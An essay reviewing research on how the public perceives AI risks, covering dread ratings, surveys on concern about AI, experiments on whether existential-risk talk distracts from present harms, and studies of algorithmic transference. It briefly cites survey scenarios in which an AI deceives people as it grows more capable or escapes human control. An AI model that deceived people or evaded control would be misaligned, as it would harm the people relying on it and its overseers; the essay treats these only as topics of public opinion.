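The public rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest of all 71 scenarios. If dread determined perceived risk, loss of control should have the highest rating of the four. "Misused by criminals" covers much more than fraud, so some people may have thought of attacks or weapons. The question also asked about personal risk, and many people may expect to encounter a scammer sooner than a rogue AI.

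People's risk ratings also look odd as estimates of harm. The public gave AI deciding on loans a rating of 42.1 and AI destroying humanity a rating of 42.3. People may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or they may have used the scale to express general disapproval. Either way, scenarios with nearly the same risk score can pose very different dangers.

### How a shared word could carry dread

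Slovic's map compares hazards by their characteristics, but people may group them in other ways. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to judge the similarity of pairs drawn from 18 hazards, including diseases, accidents and natural disasters. Slovic and colleagues report that these judgments often differed from comparisons based on ratings of characteristics such as dread and control. For example, people thought homicide was similar to war and terrorism, although homicide's ratings were very different.

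Johnson and Tversky suggested that this sense of similarity affects how people react to bad news. After someone poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol, people seemed to grow afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods, although a poisoner could have tampered with many foods just as easily. People apparently reacted to the category "drugs" instead of the actual danger, which was poor packaging.

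The word "AI" could group different hazards together, as the category "drugs" does. Suppose a warning that AI may escape human control frightens a woman, and the next day she reads that her bank uses AI to assess loans. The two hazards would be far apart on Slovic's map, but if the shared word makes them seem like the same sort of thing, some of her dread may attach to the bank's software. The affect heuristic would then make the software look less useful as well as more dangerous, and she might want a strict law on it.

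Research on other topics gives each step some support, and experiments on hiring software by Langer and colleagues showed that labels can change how much people trust a system. This evidence doesn't show that dread in particular spreads from one AI system to another. It is also unclear how to distinguish such dread from reasonable distrust of systems with the same maker.

### When people rate what an AI system does

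Some of the evidence against a single dread of "AI" comes from a German study that asked about AI performing different tasks. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 people in the fall of 2019. They explained what AI was and randomly assigned each person to consider its use in loans, hiring or medicine. Participants then rated, from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening), how threatening they found AI that recognizes something (such as a disease), predicts how it will develop, recommends an action, or makes the decision itself. Three similarly worded questions covered each function, and the figures below are their averages.

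| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The participants found AI that detects diseases barely threatening and AI that decides whom to hire very threatening, so the word "AI" doesn't bring a fixed amount of fear with it. A statistical test of the structure of their answers also supported four related but distinct perceptions. People did miss finer differences, though. In a pilot, 304 participants couldn't distinguish AI that perceives something from AI that identifies it, so the researchers merged the two.

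People found AI much less threatening in medicine than in hiring or loans when it only recognized something, but the gap shrank a great deal when the AI made the decision. People may react to the loss of human control in much the same way wherever it happens, which would be a reason to expect them to lump together AI systems that act on their own. The ratings may also have converged because they were nearing the top of the scale.

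The participants weren't representative of Germans, since 82% had the country's highest school-leaving qualification, and better-educated people may draw more distinctions. They also answered three years before ChatGPT came out. The researchers measured threat, which is related to dread but isn't the same as a score on Slovic's dread factor.

Gabbiadini and colleagues used a different list of applications and reached a different conclusion about medicine. They started with 95 AI applications and kept the 25 that people best knew and recognized as AI. When they grouped these by perceived social risk and social value, they got six clusters, and people thought the medical uses, such as assisted surgery, were the riskiest. The results may be compatible, because detecting a disease is very different from assisting in surgery. But they show that "medical AI" is itself too broad a category to get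 a stable risk rating.

Other researchers surveyed 325 people and measured the perceived risks of narrow AI and AGI separately. They based the narrow-AI measure on risks that the public already associated with AI. For AGI, they described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenarios in which an AI deceives people as its intelligence grows, and asked how plausible and how probable these were. Ratings of narrow AI's risk varied with people's scores for Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and psychopathy. Ratings of AGI's risk were linked to such traits among people who said they knew something about machine learning.

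Different people stood out on the two measures, so the measures probably capture somewhat different attitudes. But judging a story plausible isn't the same as fearing it, so the survey can't show whether people dread AGI more than narrow AI, or whether dread of one adds to dread of the other. A fair comparison would measure attitudes toward both kinds of AI on the same scales.

### Averages and individuals

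The main criticism of the psychometric model is that it relies on average ratings. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that averaging makes the model look far more powerful than it is, because the model explains differences between hazards well but differences between people poorly. Averaging 95 people's ratings cuts the random error in each hazard's score to about a tenth of one person's, but it also removes real disagreements. The resulting pattern is tidy, but few individuals may share it.

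Slovic and colleagues' own data show that the difference can be large. They reanalyzed the 95 laypeople's ratings of the 30 hazards to test, for each hazard, whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier.

| Characteristic | Correlation with perceived risk across hazards | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |
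| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Wish to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Dread therefore accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between people judging the same hazard.

Slovic and colleagues called this modest support for applying the theory to individuals and gave several reasons to expect low figures. Single answers contain careless mistakes, and people use scales differently. If everyone dreads a hazard, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others, even if it strongly affects how all of them judge the risk. They also cited Gardner and colleagues, who recruited 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental activists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers.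 Many of the relationships found in studies that averaged people's answers reappeared in this group.

These replies are fair, but they don't justify every use of the model. A minister who wants to know which technologies will cause an outcry can rely on averages, but averages can't establish that individual people confuse chatbots with superintelligence. Two hazards can be close together on a map of averages even if no one thinks them alike, because half the participants may dread only the first and the other half only the second.

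The AI data have a similar problem. In Brauner and colleagues' study, perceived risk and benefit explained 82% of the variation in overall value between members of the public and 96% of the variation between scenarios. For academics, the figures were 55% and 92%. Even the lower figures come from averages, because each person's score combines 15 scenarios. Risk, benefit and value may also all partly reflect whether someone likes the idea, so it isn't surprising that two of them predict the third.

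### Do dread and unknown risk stay separate?

Recent studies also raise doubts about whether people's judgments have two dimensions. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built the Basel Risk Norms, a collection of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination and artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on nine psychometric scales much like those of 1978. The scales explained about 82% of the differences in average riskiness ratings.

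In this larger set, hazards that frightened people also tended to seem unfamiliar, so the two qualities were hard to separate. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the scales, but most of that came from the first, which correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Ratings of newness and of whether people understand a risk correlated at least as strongly with the first component as with the second.

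The Basel Risk Norms provide little evidence about whether people lump different AI systems together, because participants rated single words and two-word phrases and so judged "artificial intelligence" as a whole. Hussain and colleagues also finished collecting the ratings on October 10, 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

A second challenge comes from *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), which used three sets of survey data on Americans' perceptions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The core of the model held up. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always belonged to the dread factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists always belonged to the unknown factor. But for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

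If control also formed a separate dimension for AI risks, that would matter because control is central to many complaints about AI. A person whose benefits depend on a computer's decision has no say in it, and neither would anyone living under a superintelligence that had escaped its makers. Welfare software and superintelligence might therefore sit close together on the control dimension, while staying far apart on how many people they could kill. People who worried about both because of the lack of control would be noticing something the two have in common, and a right to refuse or appeal an automated decision might address their concern about welfare software better than a ban would.

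Researchers could test this by having people rate a few dozen specific uses of AI on the full set of scales. Slovic and colleagues proposed the same exercise for different kinds of railroad accidents, since a collision and a chemical fire may have little in common besides involving a railroad.

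## Whether people tell AI risks apart

In surveys that cover many AI risks, people who worry more than others about one risk usually worry more about the rest too, as if they had a single fear of AI. That seems to conflict with a second finding, that people worry much more about some risks than about others. If only the first finding were true, a government could not use a poll about "AI" to decide which danger to tackle first.

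### A general worry

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 American adults about 16 possible problems with AI, including deepfakes, job losses, superintelligence and the possibility of AI systems suffering. Participants rated the problems one at a time, in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

Travis M.'s *Study Report* found a positive correlation between every pair of concerns, with an average of 0.48. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, the technique behind Slovic's map, but used it to compare people rather than hazards. One factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers, far more than any other, and Travis M. concluded that each person has an overall level of concern about AI.

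Travis M. treats the correlations and the factor analysis as two separate tests, but they are nearly the same result. If *n* concerns all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first factor's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With 16 concerns and an average correlation of 0.48, the factor's share of the variance comes to 51%, so its size follows from the average correlation.

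The correlation is also only moderate, at 0.48, so worry about one risk typically accounts for about 23% of the variation in worry about another. The rest is partly real differences between people's worries about the two risks and partly careless answering. The study can't separate these because it asked about each concern only once.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern by sorting people into groups. It used the answers of 5,255 American adults to a Pew survey from August 2024. Six questions measured how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. Three more covered whether AI made them more excited or more concerned, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation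 had gone far enough.

The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. The model calculates how likely any set of answers is by adding up, over all the groups:

(share of people in the group) × (product of the group's probabilities of giving each answer)

For example, members of the most worried group had a 94% chance of saying they were extremely concerned about impersonation, 94% about personal information, and 74% about job losses, so the model predicts that about 66% of them would give all three answers. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the real answers. Rafe and colleagues chose four groups.

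| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer to the six concern questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half not too concerned or not at all concerned |

Rafe and colleagues' results on the six concerns suggest that Americans sit along a single line from low to high concern, although the paper concludes that they form distinct kinds of people. Three of the four groups, with 89% of the population, differ mostly in degree, and within each, the typical answer is the same for all six questions. The model's fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried. They stopped at four partly because a five-group version had one group with only 1.5% of people. One would expect this if the groups were slices of a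 continuous scale.

The groups differ in more than their level of alarm on one question, whether AI or humans drive better. Moderate Skeptics were the most doubtful about AI's driving, scoring 2.64 on a four-point scale where higher numbers favor human drivers, while the Extreme Alarm group scored 2.42. This suggests that a single fear of AI doesn't determine every judgment, since the most frightened people weren't the most doubtful about AI drivers.

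All six concerns are about harms AI can already cause, so the study can't show whether the general worry extends to loss of control or superintelligence. Clearer Thinking did ask about superintelligence in its survey, and concern about it was correlated with the other concerns.

### What the common factor might be

People may have a general good or bad feeling about AI that affects all their answers, as the affect heuristic predicts. The Pew data fit this explanation, since 73% of the Extreme Alarm group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 54% of Concerned Pragmatists.

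But part of the common factor seems unrelated to AI. The Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious than the other groups did. On a three-point scale where 1 meant a major problem in their community, they gave drivers distracted by cellphones an average of 1.19, against 1.45 for the AI Ambivalent group. For speeding, the averages were 1.38 and 1.59. Rafe and colleagues explain this with the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's general outlook on society shapes which hazards they fear. A simpler explanation is that some people worry more about everything, or choose stronger answers. The gaps are about a tenth of the scale's range, so a trait like this probably explains only part of the general worry about AI.

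Distrust of AI companies would be a more reasonable source of general worry. If the same few firms build the chatbots, the hiring tools and the most powerful models, someone who thinks those firms are careless has a reason to worry about all of these systems. Such distrust is common. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, found that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% have "not so much". Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

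These polls show that distrust is widespread, but not that the people who distrust the companies most also worry most about every risk. Distrust also better explains some of the 16 concerns, such as companies using artists' work without payment or gaining too much power, than others, such as students handing in AI-written essays or armies using autonomous drones. Yet the worries about essays and drones correlated with the rest too.

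Pew also asked about trusting AI itself with important decisions. The answers had associations of 0.13 to 0.18 with the six concerns, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), while the concerns had associations of 0.33 to 0.45 with one another. So distrust of AI doesn't look like the main thing the concerns share. The comparison is imperfect, because the trust question offered three answers and the concern questions five, and someone can trust AI without trusting the leaders of the companies that make it.

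Some of the correlation may come from how people fill in surveys. A bored participant who clicks "very concerned" 16 times in a row gives answers that agree perfectly without having thought about any of the worries. Latent class analysis assumes that, within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. That assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions in the Pew data, and one cluster of failures was among the six concern questions, which share a five-point scale. Rafe and colleagues treat this as a known feature of such models. A habit of giving similar answers on the same scale could also explain that cluster, but so could the questions' similar subject.

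Researchers could find out by measuring each worry in two ways, such as a rating and a choice between two risks. If people who give high ratings to everything make the same choices as everyone else, the general worry would partly reflect how they use the scale. Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions could have provided another test. About half the participants read a sentence defining each problem, and the rest also read several paragraphs with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But Travis M. compared only the averages. If vague knowledge makes people fall back on a general feeling, the correlations between concerns should have been weaker among those who read more.

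Political loyalty could become another reason that people's worries about different AI risks go together. Travis M. found that political views didn't predict overall concern in October 2025, although conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination. In an Economist poll from September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't conclude from them that a party gap has opened. But if people start answering questions about AI the way they think their party would, their worries about unrelated systems will be correlated for a reason that has little to do with the systems.

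### How people rank the risks

A habit of giving similar answers can't fully explain the responses, because it would give every risk the same average, and the averages differ. Clearer Thinking's participants worried most about misinformation, then about scams and manipulation, then about governments using AI for authoritarian control. Job losses came 4th, bias and discrimination 10th, and superintelligence 13th. The suffering of AI systems came last and was the only concern with an average below "somewhat concerned". The order in the middle is unreliable because the margins of error overlap, so superintelligence might belong a few places higher or lower. But concern was clearly higher for the top three than for the other 12, and clearly lower for AI suffering than for everything else.

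Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents were both concerned about human survival and more worried about people using AI to cause harm than about autonomous AI.

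This result is weaker evidence of fine distinctions than it looks. The wording "could potentially" is easy to agree with, and someone can be concerned about a threat they think is unlikely. Both options also describe harm to humanity, so the question compares two possible causes of disaster and provides little evidence about whether people separate disasters from ordinary harms, such as a wrong decision about a loan. A person could even give both answers while thinking of one scenario, such as someone using AI to make a weapon that threatens human survival.

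Other polls that autumn found similar rankings. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more had another worry about the models. Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it might take jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a survey in which voters, asked to choose between two worries, leaned toward AI disrupting the economy over AI escaping human control.

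In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers (AP, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

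People put human control near the top in the AP poll and superintelligence near the bottom in Clearer Thinking's. A year of news about AI may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably matters too. "Superintelligence" names one hypothetical machine, while keeping AI "under human control" could also mean having a person check a welfare decision or sit behind the wheel of a truck. Another difference is that the AP poll asked what the government should prioritize, rather than what people fear. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control AI. He might say that human control was extremely important without thinking mainly of superintelligence.

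In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey asked 2,519 American adults how risky both AI in general and generative AI would be. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the share who chose one of the two highest answers for each.

| Risky for | AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 40.3% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 32.0% |
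| You personally | 24.1% | 23.1% |

People drew a much bigger distinction between themselves and society than between the two kinds of AI. They rated generative AI as less risky for society, by eight points, but the survey's wording may partly explain this. Its description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition, the military and police, and machines that replace humans and need no supervision, while its description of generative AI mentioned only making images, text and music. The top two answers also seem to have been labeled "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI. Stricter labels would lower the figure for generative AI even if people thought both equally risky. But they would probably have lowered the figure for personal risk too, and that barely differed between the two kinds of AI.

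The same survey gives some evidence that people don't just agree with every gloomy statement about AI. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 64% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. Only 40% agreed that it would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

### Why both findings hold

Ratings of two risks can be perfectly correlated even when everyone rates one risk higher. Ann, Ben and Carla all rated job loss two points above loss of control. But calculating a correlation involves subtracting each risk's average from its ratings, which removes the two-point gap. Ann is then at +3 on both risks, Ben at 0 and Carla at −3, so the correlation is perfect.

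Real people are much less consistent than these three. When two worries vary equally between people and have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √(2 × (1 − *r*)) times that of either worry. For the correlation of 0.48 in Clearer Thinking's survey, this comes to 1.02, so the gap between two of a person's worries typically varied about as much as the worries themselves. A politician who knows that a voter is more worried about AI than most people still can't tell which risk worries that voter most. Some of the variation comes from careless answers, so people's real priorities probably vary less than this figure implies.

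The example also shows what kind of lumping in worry would matter for policy. If Ann, Ben and Carla each gave job loss and loss of control the same score, the two averages would be equal, and a lawmaker couldn't tell from them which risk to address first. Poll results come closer to this when people are asked how important broad goals are, as in the AP poll, than when they are asked about specific dangers.

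### The distraction hypothesis

Even if people can worry about several AI risks at once, talk about one might reduce their concern for another. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that fear of superintelligence makes people more afraid of ordinary software.

Its best-known supporters include Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argue that the real threat of AI is existing dangers such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They object to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. In their view, AI companies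 support such warnings with unsound research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

A *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a related case. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete over AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists have made the same complaint about tech leaders and also blame the reporters who give them a platform.

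These critics are mostly worried about regulators, companies and the press. But their argument is often taken to include the public, and that part is the easiest to test. If each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks, more worry about one would leave less for the others, and the average correlation among 16 concerns would be about −1/15, or −0.07. Clearer Thinking found an average correlation of 0.48. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that people should usually assume that claims of distraction are false.

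But some people worry more than others overall, and this could produce positive correlations between concerns even if, within each person, more worry about one risk meant less worry about another. An experiment is needed to test whether talk of catastrophe changes people's concerns.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people on the online platform Prolific. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

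The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style similar, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about AI's catastrophic risks, its benefits, and its present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In February, Hoes and Gilardi measured only capability, asking on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI would cause the problem or be capable of causing it. They then realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they measured the two separately, on scales from 1 to 10. They asked whether the outcome would occur within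 the next ten years and how significant it would be if it did. In June they used all three measures.

Without the headlines, participants in the June study rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and present harms as more likely. They gave the two about the same score for impact. A factor analysis also put catastrophic risks and present harms on separate factors. This is consistent with the single dominant factor Clearer Thinking found, because two factors can be strongly correlated, and a second factor has little to explain in a survey where only a few of the 16 items are about catastrophes.

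The table below shows how many points the catastrophe headlines moved people's answers on each scale. The figures in brackets are P values, the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted them upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
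|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

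The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the lower four rows would show negative numbers. Only one number there is negative, from the May study, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. Its adjusted P value was just above the conventional threshold for significance.

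That drop is the largest effect in the table, so it deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. It didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The June effect and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. However, half of the participants in May were British, while none in June were. Participants in May also rated only one statement of each kind, while those in June rated several. The results therefore don't rule out some distraction among Britons, but the May result is more likely due to chance.

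The other six figures for present harms are all positive, which fits spreading worry better than distraction. In February, people who read headlines about catastrophe also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, an increase nearly two-thirds as large as the one for catastrophe itself. We would expect this if the headlines made people feel worse about AI as a whole. But the effect was smaller in June and no longer significant after adjustment, and several of the positive figures come from the same participants, so they aren't independent evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but there is no consistent evidence of spreading worry either.

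### What the experiments leave open

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterward. Someone who follows the news may see hundreds of stories about rogue AI over a year and, if editors have limited space, fewer stories about benefit claims or loan scoring as a result. Critics' fear is closer to this second effect, in which stories about catastrophe replace stories about present harms. The experiment can't test it, because it added stories of one kind without removing any of the other.

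The ratings also let participants express worry about everything, since they could give every risk a 9. Distraction is mostly about what people choose when they can't choose everything, such as which petition to sign or what to ask a candidate about. The early studies did ask participants to rank risks by impact, and the first also invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. An experiment that gave people a fixed sum to divide among AI problems would be a stricter test of distraction.

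The data are also from the first half of 2024, and the participants were Prolific users balanced by gender and ideology, who may differ from the public in other ways. By September 2026, 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reported had been following coverage of AI companies' calls to slow down. Warnings from the companies might affect people differently from a few headlines. Hoes, one of the researchers, was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

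None of this settles Hanna and Bender's main claim, that talk of existential risk distracts institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the argument into premises and checks each one. It concludes that the claim is largely unsupported, because attention to AI's immediate problems hadn't fallen and had in some cases grown alongside talk of existential risk. But that talk may still have distracted institutions somewhat, since attention to present harms might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets the evidence as counting against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between risks, even if voters worry about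 both.

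## How one system's failure is held against the others

People who learn that one AI system has failed may come to distrust others that had nothing to do with it. Polls about worry can't show whether this happens, so psychologists run experiments in which people read about one system's failure and then judge a different system. If people generalize this way, a scandal over welfare software could turn voters against hospital software that works well, or alert them to hospital software that has the same fault.

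### Algorithm aversion and algorithmic transference

Suppose a bank's loan software wrongly rejects a customer. Algorithm aversion is when people lose more trust in that software than they would in a loan officer who made the same mistake. Algorithmic transference is when they hold the mistake against other banks' software too. Someone can show aversion without transference, for example by moving to a bank that uses a different program.

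Algorithm aversion seems to depend on circumstances. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser until they saw them make mistakes, and then avoided the algorithm more. But in two studies with 1,199 people, Tariq and Koehler found that this harsher judgment of algorithms shrank when participants learned that algorithms usually make the decision in question. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. If the effect depends on what people are used to, it may fade as AI spreads.

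People who lose trust in a system that makes mistakes are often just learning how reliable it is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI tool that got diagrams wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People relied on the tool less when they saw more errors. That would count as aversion to AI only if they were slower to give up on a human illustrator with the same record.

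### Errors in benefit payments

Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 preregistered studies of transference with 3,724 people. Study 1a used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. In 2016 an algorithm used by the state cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read this story, and the other half read it with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, would miscalculate disability benefits for the state of Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

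Three other studies used different errors and different participants. The table gives the average rating of how likely the second algorithm or person was to fail.

| Study | Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b: social security | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
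| 1c: fraud accusations | 202 people with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2: unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The effect is consistent but modest. In Study 1a, a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than one who read about the human about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so people generalized from the human failure too, but to a lesser degree.

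These comparisons also lack a group that read about no failure. Participants might already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials, and the ratings would then differ even if the story had changed nobody's mind. In Study 2 the researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. That figure covered all calculations, so participants could still assume that algorithms made most of the errors.

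Wording may also matter. In an experiment in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, people who had seen a system err gave it an average trust rating of 67 if it was labeled "AI" and 63 if it was labeled "algorithm". Longoni and colleagues mostly used "algorithm", so a story about "AI" might have produced a somewhat different result.

### Why algorithms seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain transference by out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of our own. A nurse knows that nurses differ but may think accountants are much the same. When the researchers asked 300 people how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials, the averages were 1.86 for algorithms and 5.34 for humans, out of 7. If people see algorithms as an out-group whose members are alike, they will treat one algorithm's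 failure as good evidence about others.

Study 2 measured this directly. Participants rated how similar they thought the algorithms (or people) doing such work around the country were to one another, and the averages were 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that goes through some other measure and the part left over:

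0.67 (total gap in expected failure) ≈ 0.48 (through perceived similarity) + 0.19 (left over)

The 0.48 is the 1.14-point gap in perceived similarity multiplied by about 0.42, the extra failure people expected for each point of similarity. The remaining 0.19 was too small to distinguish from zero. People might also blame a human's mistake on a bad day and an algorithm's on something permanent, but this explained almost none of the gap in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called the algorithms similar to justify their prediction.

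Participants in Study 2 also took a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalized as much as low scorers. This counts against the idea that transference comes from ignorance about AI. But the quiz tested general knowledge, and someone could answer every question correctly without knowing the relevant fact here, whether Michigan and Arkansas bought their software from the same contractor.

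In Study 3, some of the 403 participants read that states use different contractors and that the algorithms have too little in common to be easily grouped together. They gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who weren't told this. The equivalent statement about human staff made no difference, and the remaining gap between algorithms (4.64) and people (4.45) could be due to chance. This is better evidence for the explanation than Study 2, because the researchers changed how similar the algorithms seemed instead of only measuring it.

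It also makes the participants look fairly reasonable, since they revised their estimate when they learned something relevant. The article's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize". The researchers argue this because agencies build their own systems or hire various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to be similar, but participants in the other studies had no way of knowing that.

### Human oversight and applying for benefits

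Adding a human decision-maker also removed transference. In Study 5, 304 people read about a failure in Michigan and then judged a planned system in Ohio. On average, they rated expected failure at 5.39 if an algorithm would decide alone and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision. People who read about a human failure and judged another human gave an average rating of 4.60. Longoni and colleagues think the human stops people from seeing the system as an outsider. A simpler explanation is that people expect an official to catch the errors. That expectation may be too optimistic, since Tusikov and Haggart found that overworked staff tend to defer to such software.

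Transference could do harm if it discourages people from claiming money they are entitled to. In Study 6a, 299 people rated how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits if they needed them and their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to calculate the payments. Higher numbers meant they were less likely to apply, and the averages were 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. In Study 6b, 201 parents and expectant parents answered the same question about support for poor families, and the gap was larger, 3.97 versus 2.93.

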